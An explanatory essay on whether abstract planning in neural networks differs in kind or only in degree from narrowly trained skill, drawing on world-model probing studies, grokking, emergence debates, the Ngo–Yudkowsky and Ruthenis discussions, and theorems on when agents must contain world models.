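# From narrow training tasks to abstract planning in neural networks: a difference in kind or of degree

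## What the question asks

Neural networks learn from examples drawn from a limited set of tasks. Abstract planning is planning in a domain that a system has not practiced in and knows only from a description or from concepts it learned elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether it requires a mechanism that narrowly trained networks lack, which would make the difference one of kind, or only more, or broader, use of mechanisms they already have, which would make it one of degree.

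Two imaginary systems illustrate the disagreement. The first is a network that predicts a planet's next position from its past ones. It has done only this, for millions of orbits, and is very accurate. The second plans a flight to the same planet. It must choose a launch date and the direction and length of a burn, work out where each choice would put the spacecraft months later, and reject the choices that would bring it to a place the planet has already left.

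The first system lacks a goal and a way to output a launch date, but a programmer could supply both in an afternoon with a search routine that tries launch dates and calls the network to find where the planet will be. It is harder to supply knowledge of how the spacecraft moves. No training example contained an engine, so the network has had no occasion to learn how thrust changes a path. How much of the missing knowledge it already has depends on how it predicts the planet's position. If it uses something equivalent to the law of gravity, it has much of what it needs, because the same law governs the spacecraft between burns. It has hardly any if it relies on a good fit to the shapes that planetary paths happen to have. Both kinds of network would give the same positions for the planet, so checking those positions can't show which kind it is. Researchers have trained networks on orbits to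 see which kind they get.

### What training produces

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a program feeds it an example, compares its output with the desired output, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way: w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight), and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this with further examples, often millions of times, is called gradient descent. The loss depends on the network's outputs and not on how it computes them, so any internal method that gets the training examples right will achieve a low loss. Several methods usually fit the examples,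 and a learner's tendency towards some of them over others is called its inductive bias.

The task distribution is the range of tasks and situations that the training examples come from, and it is narrow if they resemble one another closely. The planet predictor's is extremely narrow. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in training. These cases can differ from the training examples a little or a lot, so we learn very little from the claim that a network generalises unless we know how much they differ. For the planet predictor, next year's positions of the same planet differ only a little, a comet on a long thin orbit differs more, and a spacecraft with its engine running differs more still.

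*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an example that illustrates most of the remaining terms. Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises each route she needs as a list of turns, such as left on Third Street and then left at the second stoplight on the way to the hardware store. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth does better everywhere else, and she can also use what she learned to avoid rush-hour traffic or to lay out the streets of another town.

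Alice uses heuristics, learned rules that link situations to good actions without working out the consequences. Beth plans by working out where the possible turns would take her and comparing the results with where she wants to be. Planning in this sense doesn't include carrying out the steps, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) treats separately as execution, since a driver with a perfect plan can still miss a turn. Beth has taken a world model from the map, an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change that can be used to answer more than one question. It is a causal model if it also represents the effects of outside changes, such as the council closing a bridge.

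The literature uses "world model" more loosely than this. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition, and published definitions differ. A survey, *World Models* (2026), defines a world model as a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. The planet predictor doesn't meet this definition because it takes no actions. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) instead require that the network's computation pass through a representation of whatever generated the data. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. If its network turns the camera image into a state on a floor plan of the room, and that state is enough to determine what the motors do, the network uses the floor plan as a world model. They add conditions to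 exclude cases where such a representation follows trivially from the data or the task.

After training, a model can still pick up a task from examples or a description in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is roughly like handing Beth the map of a second town as she gets off the train. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. When a model in a harness plans well, the harness may be doing some of the planning, as the programmer's search routine would for launch dates.

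Alice and Beth have counterparts among real networks. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. They trained one network only on shortest routes. For pairs of start and destination that were not in its training data, it gave a true shortest route 97% of the time, so it appeared to have a map of the streets. Then they forced detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest. Its rides were valid 66% of the time when they replaced 1% of turns, 6% of the time when they replaced 10%, and never when they replaced half. Another network, trained on random routes through the same streets, still produced valid rides 93% of the time with half its turns replaced.

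Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside such networks. Using probes, which are simple models that read a given quantity from a network's internal activity, they identified the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but for only 12.7% in the shortest-route network. They also intervened on activations, changing the internal activity while the network ran to see whether its behaviour changed as a hypothesis predicted. When they overwrote the taxi's position in the random-walk network with that of an intersection next to the goal, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit. They attribute most of this network's errors to losing track of the taxi's position on a map that is actually good, whereas Vafa and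 colleagues had judged from outputs alone that even this network was very far from the true street map.

The same kind of network, under the same kind of training, can therefore end up nearer to Alice or to Beth. The amount of data may explain some of the contrast, since there were 91 million random walks and 31 million varied shortest routes. Network size does not explain it, because a network as large as the random-walk one reached only 17.1% on the position test when trained on slightly varied shortest routes. In a run that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the map developed in stages, with legal turns and direction maturing before exact position.

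### Ngo's two approaches

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, drew a similar contrast between ways of building AI in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In what he calls the task-based approach, people optimise a system specifically for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. He places in this category the reinforcement-learning agents of the time, which learned by trial and reward to play Go, StarCraft or Dota and did well only at tasks they had practised at length. In the generalisation-based approach, a system takes on new tasks with little or no training on them, using what it learned from other tasks. His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which learned to predict the next word of a text and then achieved the best results of its day on many other language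 tasks without further training.

Ngo expected the second approach to matter because some jobs offer too little training data. A developer can generate endless games of Go but not endless companies to run, and a chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the rivals, the government and how all of these will change. Humans manage such jobs even though evolution and childhood trained them mostly on other things. In a later interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that a system can simply memorise heuristics in a narrow domain, but that long time spans, varied environments or scarce data call for something that can "get more out of less".

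Ngo also regards the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, mainly because the division into tasks can be quite arbitrary. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned by playing against itself and then, by his account, faced human opponents with other strategies and styles. Playing humans could be described as the same task or as a second task to which AlphaZero generalised, but either way it is very similar to self-play.

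If the observer decides where one task ends and the next begins, then nearly every network can do "tasks it never trained on", so that ability cannot mark a difference in kind. Using it to argue for such a difference would require a measure of how far apart two tasks are, and there is no agreed measure. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* acknowledges this and says only that generality "admits of degrees".

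### Three questions in one

Asking whether the difference is one of kind combines at least three questions: whether the network now computes its answers by a new mechanism, whether its score on some test jumps, and whether it can handle domains where it used to fail altogether. People often infer a new mechanism from a jump in the score, or the absence of one from a score that changes smoothly, but neither inference is sound.

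The first example is a network that developed a new mechanism during training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until, after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. By then the network was using a different method. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the angles using the trigonometric identities for sums, and scores each candidate answer c with terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. These terms all peak at the right answer. The network relies almost entirely on five values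 of w.

The new method developed before the network visibly improved. The researchers removed those five frequencies from the output at successive stages of training and measured how much worse the network then did on its training pairs. The damage grew steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, so the network was coming to depend on the circle. During that period its ordinary loss stayed flat, both on the training pairs and on the others. The improvement came afterwards, while training was clearing out the memorised answers. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights towards zero, drove the switch by favouring the circle, which needs smaller weights than the memorised table. Without this inductive bias, from weight decay or some similar constraint, the switch never happened. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the same order of events.

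This result doesn't fully support either view. A table of memorised sums and a rotation on a circle differ in kind if anything does, but gradient descent replaced the table with the rotation through thousands of small, ordinary steps.

A model's test score can jump without a new mechanism because of how the test is scored. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities "emergent" if small language models lack them and larger ones have them. Many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) observed that over 92% of the claimed cases on one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods. If an answer has L tokens (words or pieces of words, here digits), and each is right with probability p, independently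 of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the score on five-token answers from about 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, the jump in four-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models became a smooth rise.

Long tasks behave in the same way. Sinha and colleagues show that if each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model never corrects an error, it completes tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For s = 0.5, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length from 69 steps to 693. Real models don't meet these assumptions (in the paper's experiments, mistakes made further mistakes more likely), but a model can clearly complete tasks ten times longer without any new way of doing a step.

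Some jumps remain even when answers get partial credit, as Wei and colleagues found on three tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to counting wrong tokens at all, because a model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability of the correct option, the smooth measure in some multiple-choice studies, doesn't show whether the model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records that the suddenness is still in dispute, but the dispute is over how many jumps are artefacts of scoring. Showing that any of the others came from a new mechanism would require inspecting the network, rather than plotting its scores differently.

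A new mechanism does not necessarily bring new reach. The circle method is a new mechanism, but its frequencies are built for a 113-hour clock and don't work on one with 114 hours. Reach can also belong to either a learning method or a trained network. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not even play checkers, while the algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, went on to master chess and Atari games. Those algorithms still needed training on each game, so the reach was in the learning method. The flight to the planet would require reach in a network that has already finished training.

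*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) discusses the inverse-square law, an example close to the planetary case. Physicists extended this one compact concept by analogy from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. The paper reserves "emergent intelligence" for the internal use of such concepts on a broad range of problems, and it judged that language models had shown emergent capability at most. A planet predictor that contained the law in a reusable form would be a first step toward such broad use. It would still need a way to apply the law to a spacecraft, and the two camps disagree about whether more or broader training would supply one or whether only a different kind of mechanism could.

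## The arguments for each view

### The argument from narrow training

The argument that narrowly trained networks can't plan abstractly generalises from cases like the planet predictor and the engine it never met:

1. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in ways that lower the loss on the training tasks, so it does nothing to build a mechanism that would help only on other tasks. (True by the design of the method, apart from general pressures such as weight decay.)
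2. Heuristics are enough to do well on tasks that resemble one another closely. (Empirical. It holds for some narrow tasks and may fail for hard ones.)
3. Where heuristics are enough, training produces heuristics. (Empirical. It depends on the inductive bias.)
4. A network trained on narrow tasks therefore has no machinery for planning. (This follows if the steps above hold.)
5. Without that machinery, the network can't plan in a domain it hasn't practised in. (True by definition, although its heuristics may still happen to work there.)

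Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a version of this question in September 2021, in written conversations moderated by Nate Soares. Ngo expected that agents trained to answer questions, with little contact with the physical world, would lack many of the traits needed to achieve goals there, because training would have done little to reward those traits. For example, an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days might be brilliant at interpreting the data but forget what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed a long memory.

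Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, its developers had trained it on passages of about 380 tokens and found that it also worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo didn't find this tenfold increase surprising. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, though he assumed it would come eventually. Both men therefore expected abilities to extend somewhat beyond the training tasks, but they disagreed about how far.

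Yudkowsky's example of a red car shows why abilities learned on narrow tasks can extend beyond those tasks. A system trained to drive only red cars can also drive blue ones, since the patterns that steer a car don't depend on its paint. How far the ability extends depends on whether a new task differs from the old one in something like colour or in something like having an engine. We can't work this out just from the fact that training rewarded only red-car driving.

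There is evidence for and against the claim that training produces heuristics wherever they are enough. The Manhattan network trained on shortest routes supports it, since the network gave excellent routes but had a poor map. The network that learned clock arithmetic is evidence against it, because weight decay led it to a general method even though a memorised table was enough for its training pairs. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect exceptions. Some problems break up into very many subproblems, and training may find one set of overlapping patterns that handles them all before it finds a separate solution for each. A narrow task, meaning one whose examples look alike, could therefore still be hard enough to produce something general.

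Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Our ancestors don't seem to have faced a much wider range of environments than chimpanzees did. Natural selection rewarded skills like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the brains it produced could later do nuclear physics. Ngo answered that humans evolved under a constraint that networks don't share. A genome is too small to pass on what the parents knew, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours a general ability to learn. Yudkowsky agreed that this bottleneck had made people better at novel tasks. The human case shows that fairly narrow pressures can produce a general planner, but it is weak evidence that they usually do, since many other species evolved under similar pressures without becoming able to do physics.

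Even if all five steps hold, they don't establish a difference in kind, because the cause in the argument is narrow data, which a developer can remove by collecting broader data. If the network then learns to plan, it may have developed a new mechanism or it may be using its old ones more widely, and the argument is compatible with both. Establishing a difference in kind requires another premise, for example that no amount of broader data would produce planning without a different network design or training method.

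Ngo thought that reasoning about one's effects on the world was "something that you can have a little bit of", and that the amount might depend on the training data. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered much less than the facilities needed to do any of it. He said that asking the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine isn't very different from asking for millions of them, because nearly all the difficulty is in making the first. If causal reasoning is like the vaccine, a network that shows a little of it already has most of what abstract planning requires, whereas on Ngo's view the network may still lack most of it. Yudkowsky did allow for something in between, a system that reasons about causes in one preprogrammed domain and keeps that ability separate from the rest of what it does.

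### From cause and resource to the planets

The opposing argument is that a model of the planets can be built from concepts a network could learn on ordinary tasks.

1. A network trained on games, stories and household tasks meets many things that are limited and that someone can spend or conserve, such as money, fuel and time. One concept of a resource covers them all more cheaply than dozens of separate ones. In the same way, it acquires a concept of cause: change one thing and another changes.
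2. With these concepts it can describe the state of an unfamiliar system by listing the quantities that matter and what each can turn into. For a planet, these are its position and its velocity.
3. The concept of cause turns the list into dynamics. A planet's velocity keeps changing, so something must be changing it, and the change always points towards the Sun.
4. The concept of a resource adds a budget. A planet moving towards the Sun loses height and gains speed, as if it were paying for one with the other. In symbols, v²/2 − GM/r stays constant, where v is the planet's speed, r its distance from the Sun, M the Sun's mass and G the gravitational constant.
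5. The resulting model can answer questions about more than planets. A spacecraft keeps to the same budget between burns. Its fuel is a resource in the everyday sense, and a burn is a cause that changes its velocity. The network can now compare launch dates.

People who think the difference is one of degree find the list persuasive because nothing in it looks like a new mechanism. But the argument rests on some large assumptions, including that the network's concepts aren't confined to the domains where it learned them. A network could easily have one representation for gold in a trading game and an unrelated one for fuel in a racing game, and then it would have no concept of a resource to carry over to the planets.

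People carry concepts over from one task to another. In an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that humans have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, yet they still design cars. He told Ngo that people prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about handaxes and about one another. In a later discussion, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), he described a similar progression for machines. A system first makes plans in Super Mario Brothers that take account of the Goombas, the game's simplest enemies, then plans in StarCraft that take account of its opponents, and later plans that take account of the people who wrote the text it learned from. Yudkowsky presented the last kind of planning as growing directly out of the first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this would happen eventually but wasn't sure it would happen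 that quickly.

The network also needs a way to combine its concepts. It has to treat height and speed as contributing to one conserved total, though no training example ever paired them. It then needs enough search to find the right formula for that total among many wrong ones. Knowing that something is conserved isn't enough to identify the formula, because a different one would work if the Sun's pull weakened with distance in some other way. The network would therefore have to test candidates against observations. Kepler had concepts of cause and quantity and the best observations of Mars then available, and it still took him years to arrive at the ellipse.

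The hardest step is probably from a resource to a conserved quantity. Nobody owns or spends a planet's energy. To get from "something I can run out of" to "a total that never changes", the network has to keep only half of what the first concept meant, which amounts to making a new concept. Someone who believes in a difference in kind can accept the other steps and object to this one, arguing that a network can apply the concepts that training gave it but can't make new ones and plan with them.

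### Deep and shallow patterns

Much of the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky was about the difference between deep and shallow ways of solving problems. Yudkowsky did not define a deep pattern and said he had had little luck explaining the idea, but he described the kind of problem he had in mind as searching for an action whose result would score highly. For example, a person can obtain food in different environments, so something in them must be finding whichever movements lead to food in each one.

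When a cat misses a mouse, the failure slightly adjusts parts of its brain. On later hunts, those parts all push towards catching the mouse, mostly without any obvious search for a plan at the time. Humans learn this way too, but they also do more explicit searching than cats, which Yudkowsky thinks is part of why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on a rough test for shallowness, which is whether a system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate this with a model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. He then admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had shown the two tasks to be very close together. Without an agreed measure of distance between tasks, success on this test may indicate depth or only that the example wasn't really outside the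 training data.

Yudkowsky described GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, as a vast number of memorised shallow patterns interacting, and he suspected that adding more layers to such a model would not be enough to produce general intelligence. He also noted that, unlike DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, GPT-3 can't search more deeply on request. But he also counted GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3 had a simpler design than Yudkowsky had thought such generality would require. His point about search applies less to later language models, because developers have trained them to reason at length before they answer, and more reasoning often gives better answers.

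Yudkowsky thought a system might prove a famous open conjecture, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of fairly shallow proof patterns and searching very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He also thought it possible, though not likely, that shallow patterns would overlap and recombine into a planner for one field of engineering. If that can happen, planning within a field doesn't require depth. The case for a difference in kind is then strongest for planning across fields. The flight to the planet requires this kind of planning from a network that knows only orbits.

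In a summary he discussed with Yudkowsky, Shah said he expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced the long, effective plans Yudkowsky had in mind. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper qualitative change. Soares accepted a similar description of his own view. He still expected a "phase shift" once systems could make sufficiently deep plans, though he admitted that he had already been surprised by how far shallow patterns could go. These exchanges don't settle what the change would consist of, which a 2023 essay tried to explain.

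### Whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis compared this to Turing-completeness, the property of being able to run any program that any computer can run, given enough memory and time. A machine whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states doesn't have this property. It can't even check whether brackets match if they may be nested to any depth, because at some depth it runs out of states to count with. Adding an unlimited tape and rules for reading and writing on it is a small change, but it lets the machine compute anything that is computable.

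Ruthenis argues that human thought is universal in a similar way. People can model any mathematical object, at least with pen and paper, and they can combine objects into new ones, such as chess moves into a strategy or traders into a market. The new objects follow their own rules, which people can also master. Any agent in a world much larger than its mind would need this ability, since it can't know in advance what the next useful level of description will look like.

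In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis split the ability into two parts. The first builds models of new environments, including abstract ones, and has to be Turing-complete. The second is a planning algorithm that can use any model the first part builds. A system with only the first part could work out the rules of a new domain but would need practice to learn what to do there, because its learned responses would fit only the old domains. For Ruthenis, general intelligence is the ability to plan with anything the system can represent in its world model.

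Ruthenis used tic-tac-toe as an example of deriving a heuristic from a description, without practice. If you had forgotten the game entirely, and someone told you the rules an hour before you played a machine that moves at random, you would almost certainly be ready to beat it. You could play practice games in your head, but Ruthenis thought that most people would first look over the rules and see that the centre is a good square to take. This follows from the rules, since four of the eight winning lines pass through the centre, compared with three through each corner and two through each remaining square.

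The example illustrates abstract planning well, but it doesn't show that such planning takes a special algorithm. A short program that tries every possible continuation also plays perfect tic-tac-toe from the rules alone, and programmers have known how to write one for decades. Ruthenis could fairly reply that the program uses brute force, which is impractical in a large domain. But then the difference is in how efficiently a system plans from a description. The person is efficient partly because they have already learned about lines, corners, turns and blocking elsewhere.

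A commenter called cfoster0 considered three places where the supposed threshold could lie: the architecture of a mind, the learning and planning algorithms that run on it, and the content those algorithms have learned. Architecture has a sharp threshold, but it is very low. Ordinary computers crossed it long ago, and many animals seem to be on the same side of it as humans. General algorithms also exist, such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans with every computable model of its environment. But they are very inefficient, and practical approximations to them haven't brought gains comparable to those from other improvements. On this view, humans differ from other animals because of learned content, which accumulates continuously as language and culture let people pool what they learn over many generations.

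Ruthenis replied that language and culture already depend on general intelligence. An animal learns the concept of a new fruit and its use together, by tasting it, whereas a person can take in a new concept from a description and plan with it immediately. Ruthenis argued that such concepts would be useless without an algorithm that could accept them, so a species without general intelligence would never develop a culture to accumulate. The commenter thought that animals also form abstractions and plan with them, and that culture alone was a simpler explanation for the gap.

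The two sides eventually agreed that the question was empirical, but comparing animals is a poor way to answer it. Humans differ from chimpanzees in language, culture, hands and brain size all at once, so almost any theory fits. Networks are better subjects because an experimenter can vary the data while keeping the architecture and learning algorithm fixed. If broader data alone leads to planning in new domains, the network had lacked content rather than an algorithm, at least in the sense that no one had to supply a new algorithm by hand. The broader data may still have caused the network to build one itself.

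The analogy with Turing-completeness also has a flaw, because a yes-or-no requirement sets only a minimum, and ability above that minimum can vary by degree. Ruthenis wrote that general intelligence inherits its all-or-nothing character from Turing-completeness, which it requires. But a driving licence is all-or-nothing and every taxi driver needs one, yet taxi drivers still vary in how well they drive.

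Ruthenis allows for some of this variation. The general component might have little computing power at first and run only occasionally, and heuristics might often override it. The new mechanism would then appear somewhat before the new abilities, much as modern humans spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built cities. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, since a system with a weak general component would behave almost exactly like one with none.

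Language models are the essay's main case. If a model is told that an invented name, "vulpnftj", stands for −1, it can correctly add 3 and answer 2, even though it almost certainly never saw the name in training. Ruthenis explains this with a stored module for variables that has blanks for a name and a value. More abstract modules would have blanks for whole kinds of equation, and still more abstract ones for kinds of reasoning. On this account, the model adapts to a new prompt by filling in the blanks, but it cannot make a new module because only gradient descent ever did that.

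But if the modules can be as abstract as "do mathematical reasoning", it is hard to say what they leave out. A module for describing any system in terms of states, causes and conserved quantities would cover the planets. The theory would then differ from cfoster0's mainly in predicting that any set of modules, however large, has a limit beyond which the model fails. Ruthenis acknowledged that this limit would be very hard to find in models trained on nearly every known abstraction, and admitted to having nervous second thoughts because of some of their outputs.

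### A threshold without a jump

In the same discussion, Shah took a position between the two. He agreed that universality is a yes-or-no property, but he expected the factors behind it, such as the complexity and generality of a system's heuristics, to change fairly continuously. He thought a system becomes universal when these factors pass some level, and he expected no jump in ability at that point. He thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal, depending on the definition.

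Random networks give a simple picture of how this could work. When pairs of points in a very large set are joined at random, only small clusters form while the points have fewer than one link each on average. Above one link each, a single giant cluster connects a definite share S of all the points, where S = 1 − e^(−cS) and c is the average number of links per point. The share is about 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2. A giant cluster either exists or doesn't, but its share grows from zero without a jump, and the link that takes the network past the threshold is no different from the rest. If the points represent concepts and the links represent ways of using one concept together with another, a neural network could come to plan across all its domains in this way without acquiring any new kind of part.

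Ruthenis thought becoming universal would matter more than that, because a universal system could build new concepts on ones it had made itself, with no outside signal to correct it at each step, and so could improve faster than before. Shah granted that this could create a new feedback loop, but he pointed out that others already existed, such as AI helping people do AI research, and he saw no clear reason why the new one should be much stronger. He also noted that they were now discussing a sudden change in the rate of progress rather than in the level of ability. Ruthenis answered that existing scientific data probably already contain enough information for many discoveries that nobody has made, so a system that could reach them by reasoning wouldn't have to wait for experiments. This claim is partly about science, and it could be false even if a system were universal.

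### Efficiency, content and the human standard

The disagreement so far has been about what a system can do. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, a system counts as more intelligent if it can handle less familiar tasks with less prior knowledge and experience. He tried to test for this with his ARC-AGI puzzles.

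In Chollet's terms, abstract planning is the extreme case in which a system needs no practice in a new domain. One can then measure how much practice a system needs in each new domain as its training broadens. A smooth decline towards zero would fit the view that the difference is one of degree, while a long plateau followed by a sudden drop would fit Ruthenis's view. Neither curve would prove anything about the mechanism, and nor does a jump in a test score. But unlike plain test scores, this measure corrects for the amount of data.

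In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes a difference in kind at the level of mechanism, between two styles of computation. A content-specific step is appropriate only because of what the representations are about, as when someone sees dark clouds and expects rain. Other steps work for any content. We can infer B from "if A then B" and "A" whatever A and B are, and a memory can store and return an item regardless of what it is. Shea regards a basic deep network as a large set of content-specific steps and human reasoning as a mixture of both styles. He also finds both in some artificial systems, including reinforcement-learning networks that store individual episodes and look them up later.

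Shea's distinction clarifies what the planetary argument assumes. To apply "resource" to a planet's energy, a network needs an operation that treats height and speed as it would treat fuel and money, so the operation must be partly independent of content. The circle that adds numbers on a 113-hour clock lacks this independence, but language models' ability to assign a value to any invented name seems closer to it. The two styles of computation could therefore differ in kind without separating networks that learn from data from systems that plan. One network may use both styles, and how much it uses each may be a matter of degree.

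A more radical objection is to using humans as the standard at all. In 2026 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and other researchers argued that human intelligence isn't general either. People are good at the sorts of problems that mattered to their ancestors, and they seem general to themselves partly because they rarely notice the problems they can't grasp. Counting supports the literal claim. There are 2^(2^n) ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of n yes-or-no inputs. With ten inputs that is more than 10^308, and no brain could learn more than a minute fraction of them.

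If general intelligence means competence at every conceivable problem, humans don't have it, and Ruthenis loses the only example of a system past the threshold. But nearly all of those 10^308 assignments are patternless, and the essay's argument was about a world full of regularities that a mind can summarise compactly, such as the motion of the planets. The objection therefore leaves open the narrower question of whether planning from a description, in domains with compact rules, takes a mechanism that narrowly trained networks lack.

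### What each view predicts

The table lists what we should expect to see in each kind of evidence if each view is right. Most entries are inferences from the positions above, and people who hold those positions might word some entries differently.

| Evidence | Narrow-training argument | Ruthenis: all-or-nothing | cfoster0: accumulated content | Shah: continuous trends cross a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
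| Theorems | An agent with a small range of goals can do without a world model; one with a wide range can't | General competence requires one particular kind of mechanism | General methods are easy to state and too slow to explain much | A yes-or-no property can depend on quantities that vary smoothly |
| Training on broader data | Planning appears once heuristics stop being enough | More domains mastered, but each new one still takes practice until the general planner forms | Reach grows steadily with the breadth of the data | Reach grows steadily, perhaps faster after some point |
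| Networks trained on orbits | Accurate positions without the law of gravity | At most a stored version of the law, which the network can't use on new problems | The law, if the data and earlier concepts are rich enough | Partial versions of the law that become more general with better training |
| Networks' internals | Heuristics after narrow training, planning after broad training | One planner that serves every domain, or none | The same few mechanisms everywhere, working on more and more concepts | Heuristics of increasing generality, with no clean boundary |
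| Unfamiliar puzzles | Failure on puzzles unlike the training tasks | Failure wherever no stored module fits | Success wherever the network has the relevant concepts | Gradual improvement on less and less familiar puzzles |
| Problems with no answer to copy | Little success unless training rewarded finding new answers | New combinations of known methods, then a rapid run of new concepts after the threshold | New results that build on stored knowledge, at a steady pace | Increasingly original results with no sudden start |

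## Theorems on when an agent must have a world model

Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable behaviour requires a world model. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine can act intelligently just by responding to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. The theorem establishes much less than the paper's title suggests, so it doesn't refute Brooks. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it only shows, under strong assumptions, that a good regulator follows a fixed rule from states to actions. That rule could prescribe the same action in every state, and hardly anyone would call such a rule a model.

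### Choices between goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents in a finite environment. The environment has a set of states and at least two actions, and Pₛₛ′(a) is the fixed probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

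The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are ordered sequences of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

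The main assumption is that the agent's failures are bounded. For every goal up to depth n, if the best possible agent would succeed with probability p, this agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)p, where δ is the maximum failure rate. The agent must also choose its actions deterministically, but it can have any design and training.

To see how an agent's choices reveal the probabilities, suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens with some probability we don't know. We ask it either to raise its left arm and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm and then open the door more than k times. Whichever arm it raises, it then has to push, come back to the closed door and push again, so its only real choice is which result to bet on.

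We then repeat the offer for each k from 0 to 10. The better bet is the right arm when k is low and the left arm when k is high. The best possible agent switches at k = 5 if the door opens half the time and at k = 8 if it opens 80% of the time, so dividing the switching point by the number of pushes gives an estimate of the probability. A less reliable agent can make the worse bet, but only when the two results are fairly close to equally likely. With δ = 0.5 and a door that opens half the time, such an agent has to switch at 4, 5 or 6.

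More pushes give a finer estimate, but they also make the goal deeper. Each push adds two sub-goals (push the door, then get the required result), and raising an arm adds one more, so ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21. For the estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a), the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √( 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half, the top of the fraction is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. The largest possible errors at three depths are then:

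| Goal depth n | Pushes | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.224 | 0.316 | 0.707 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

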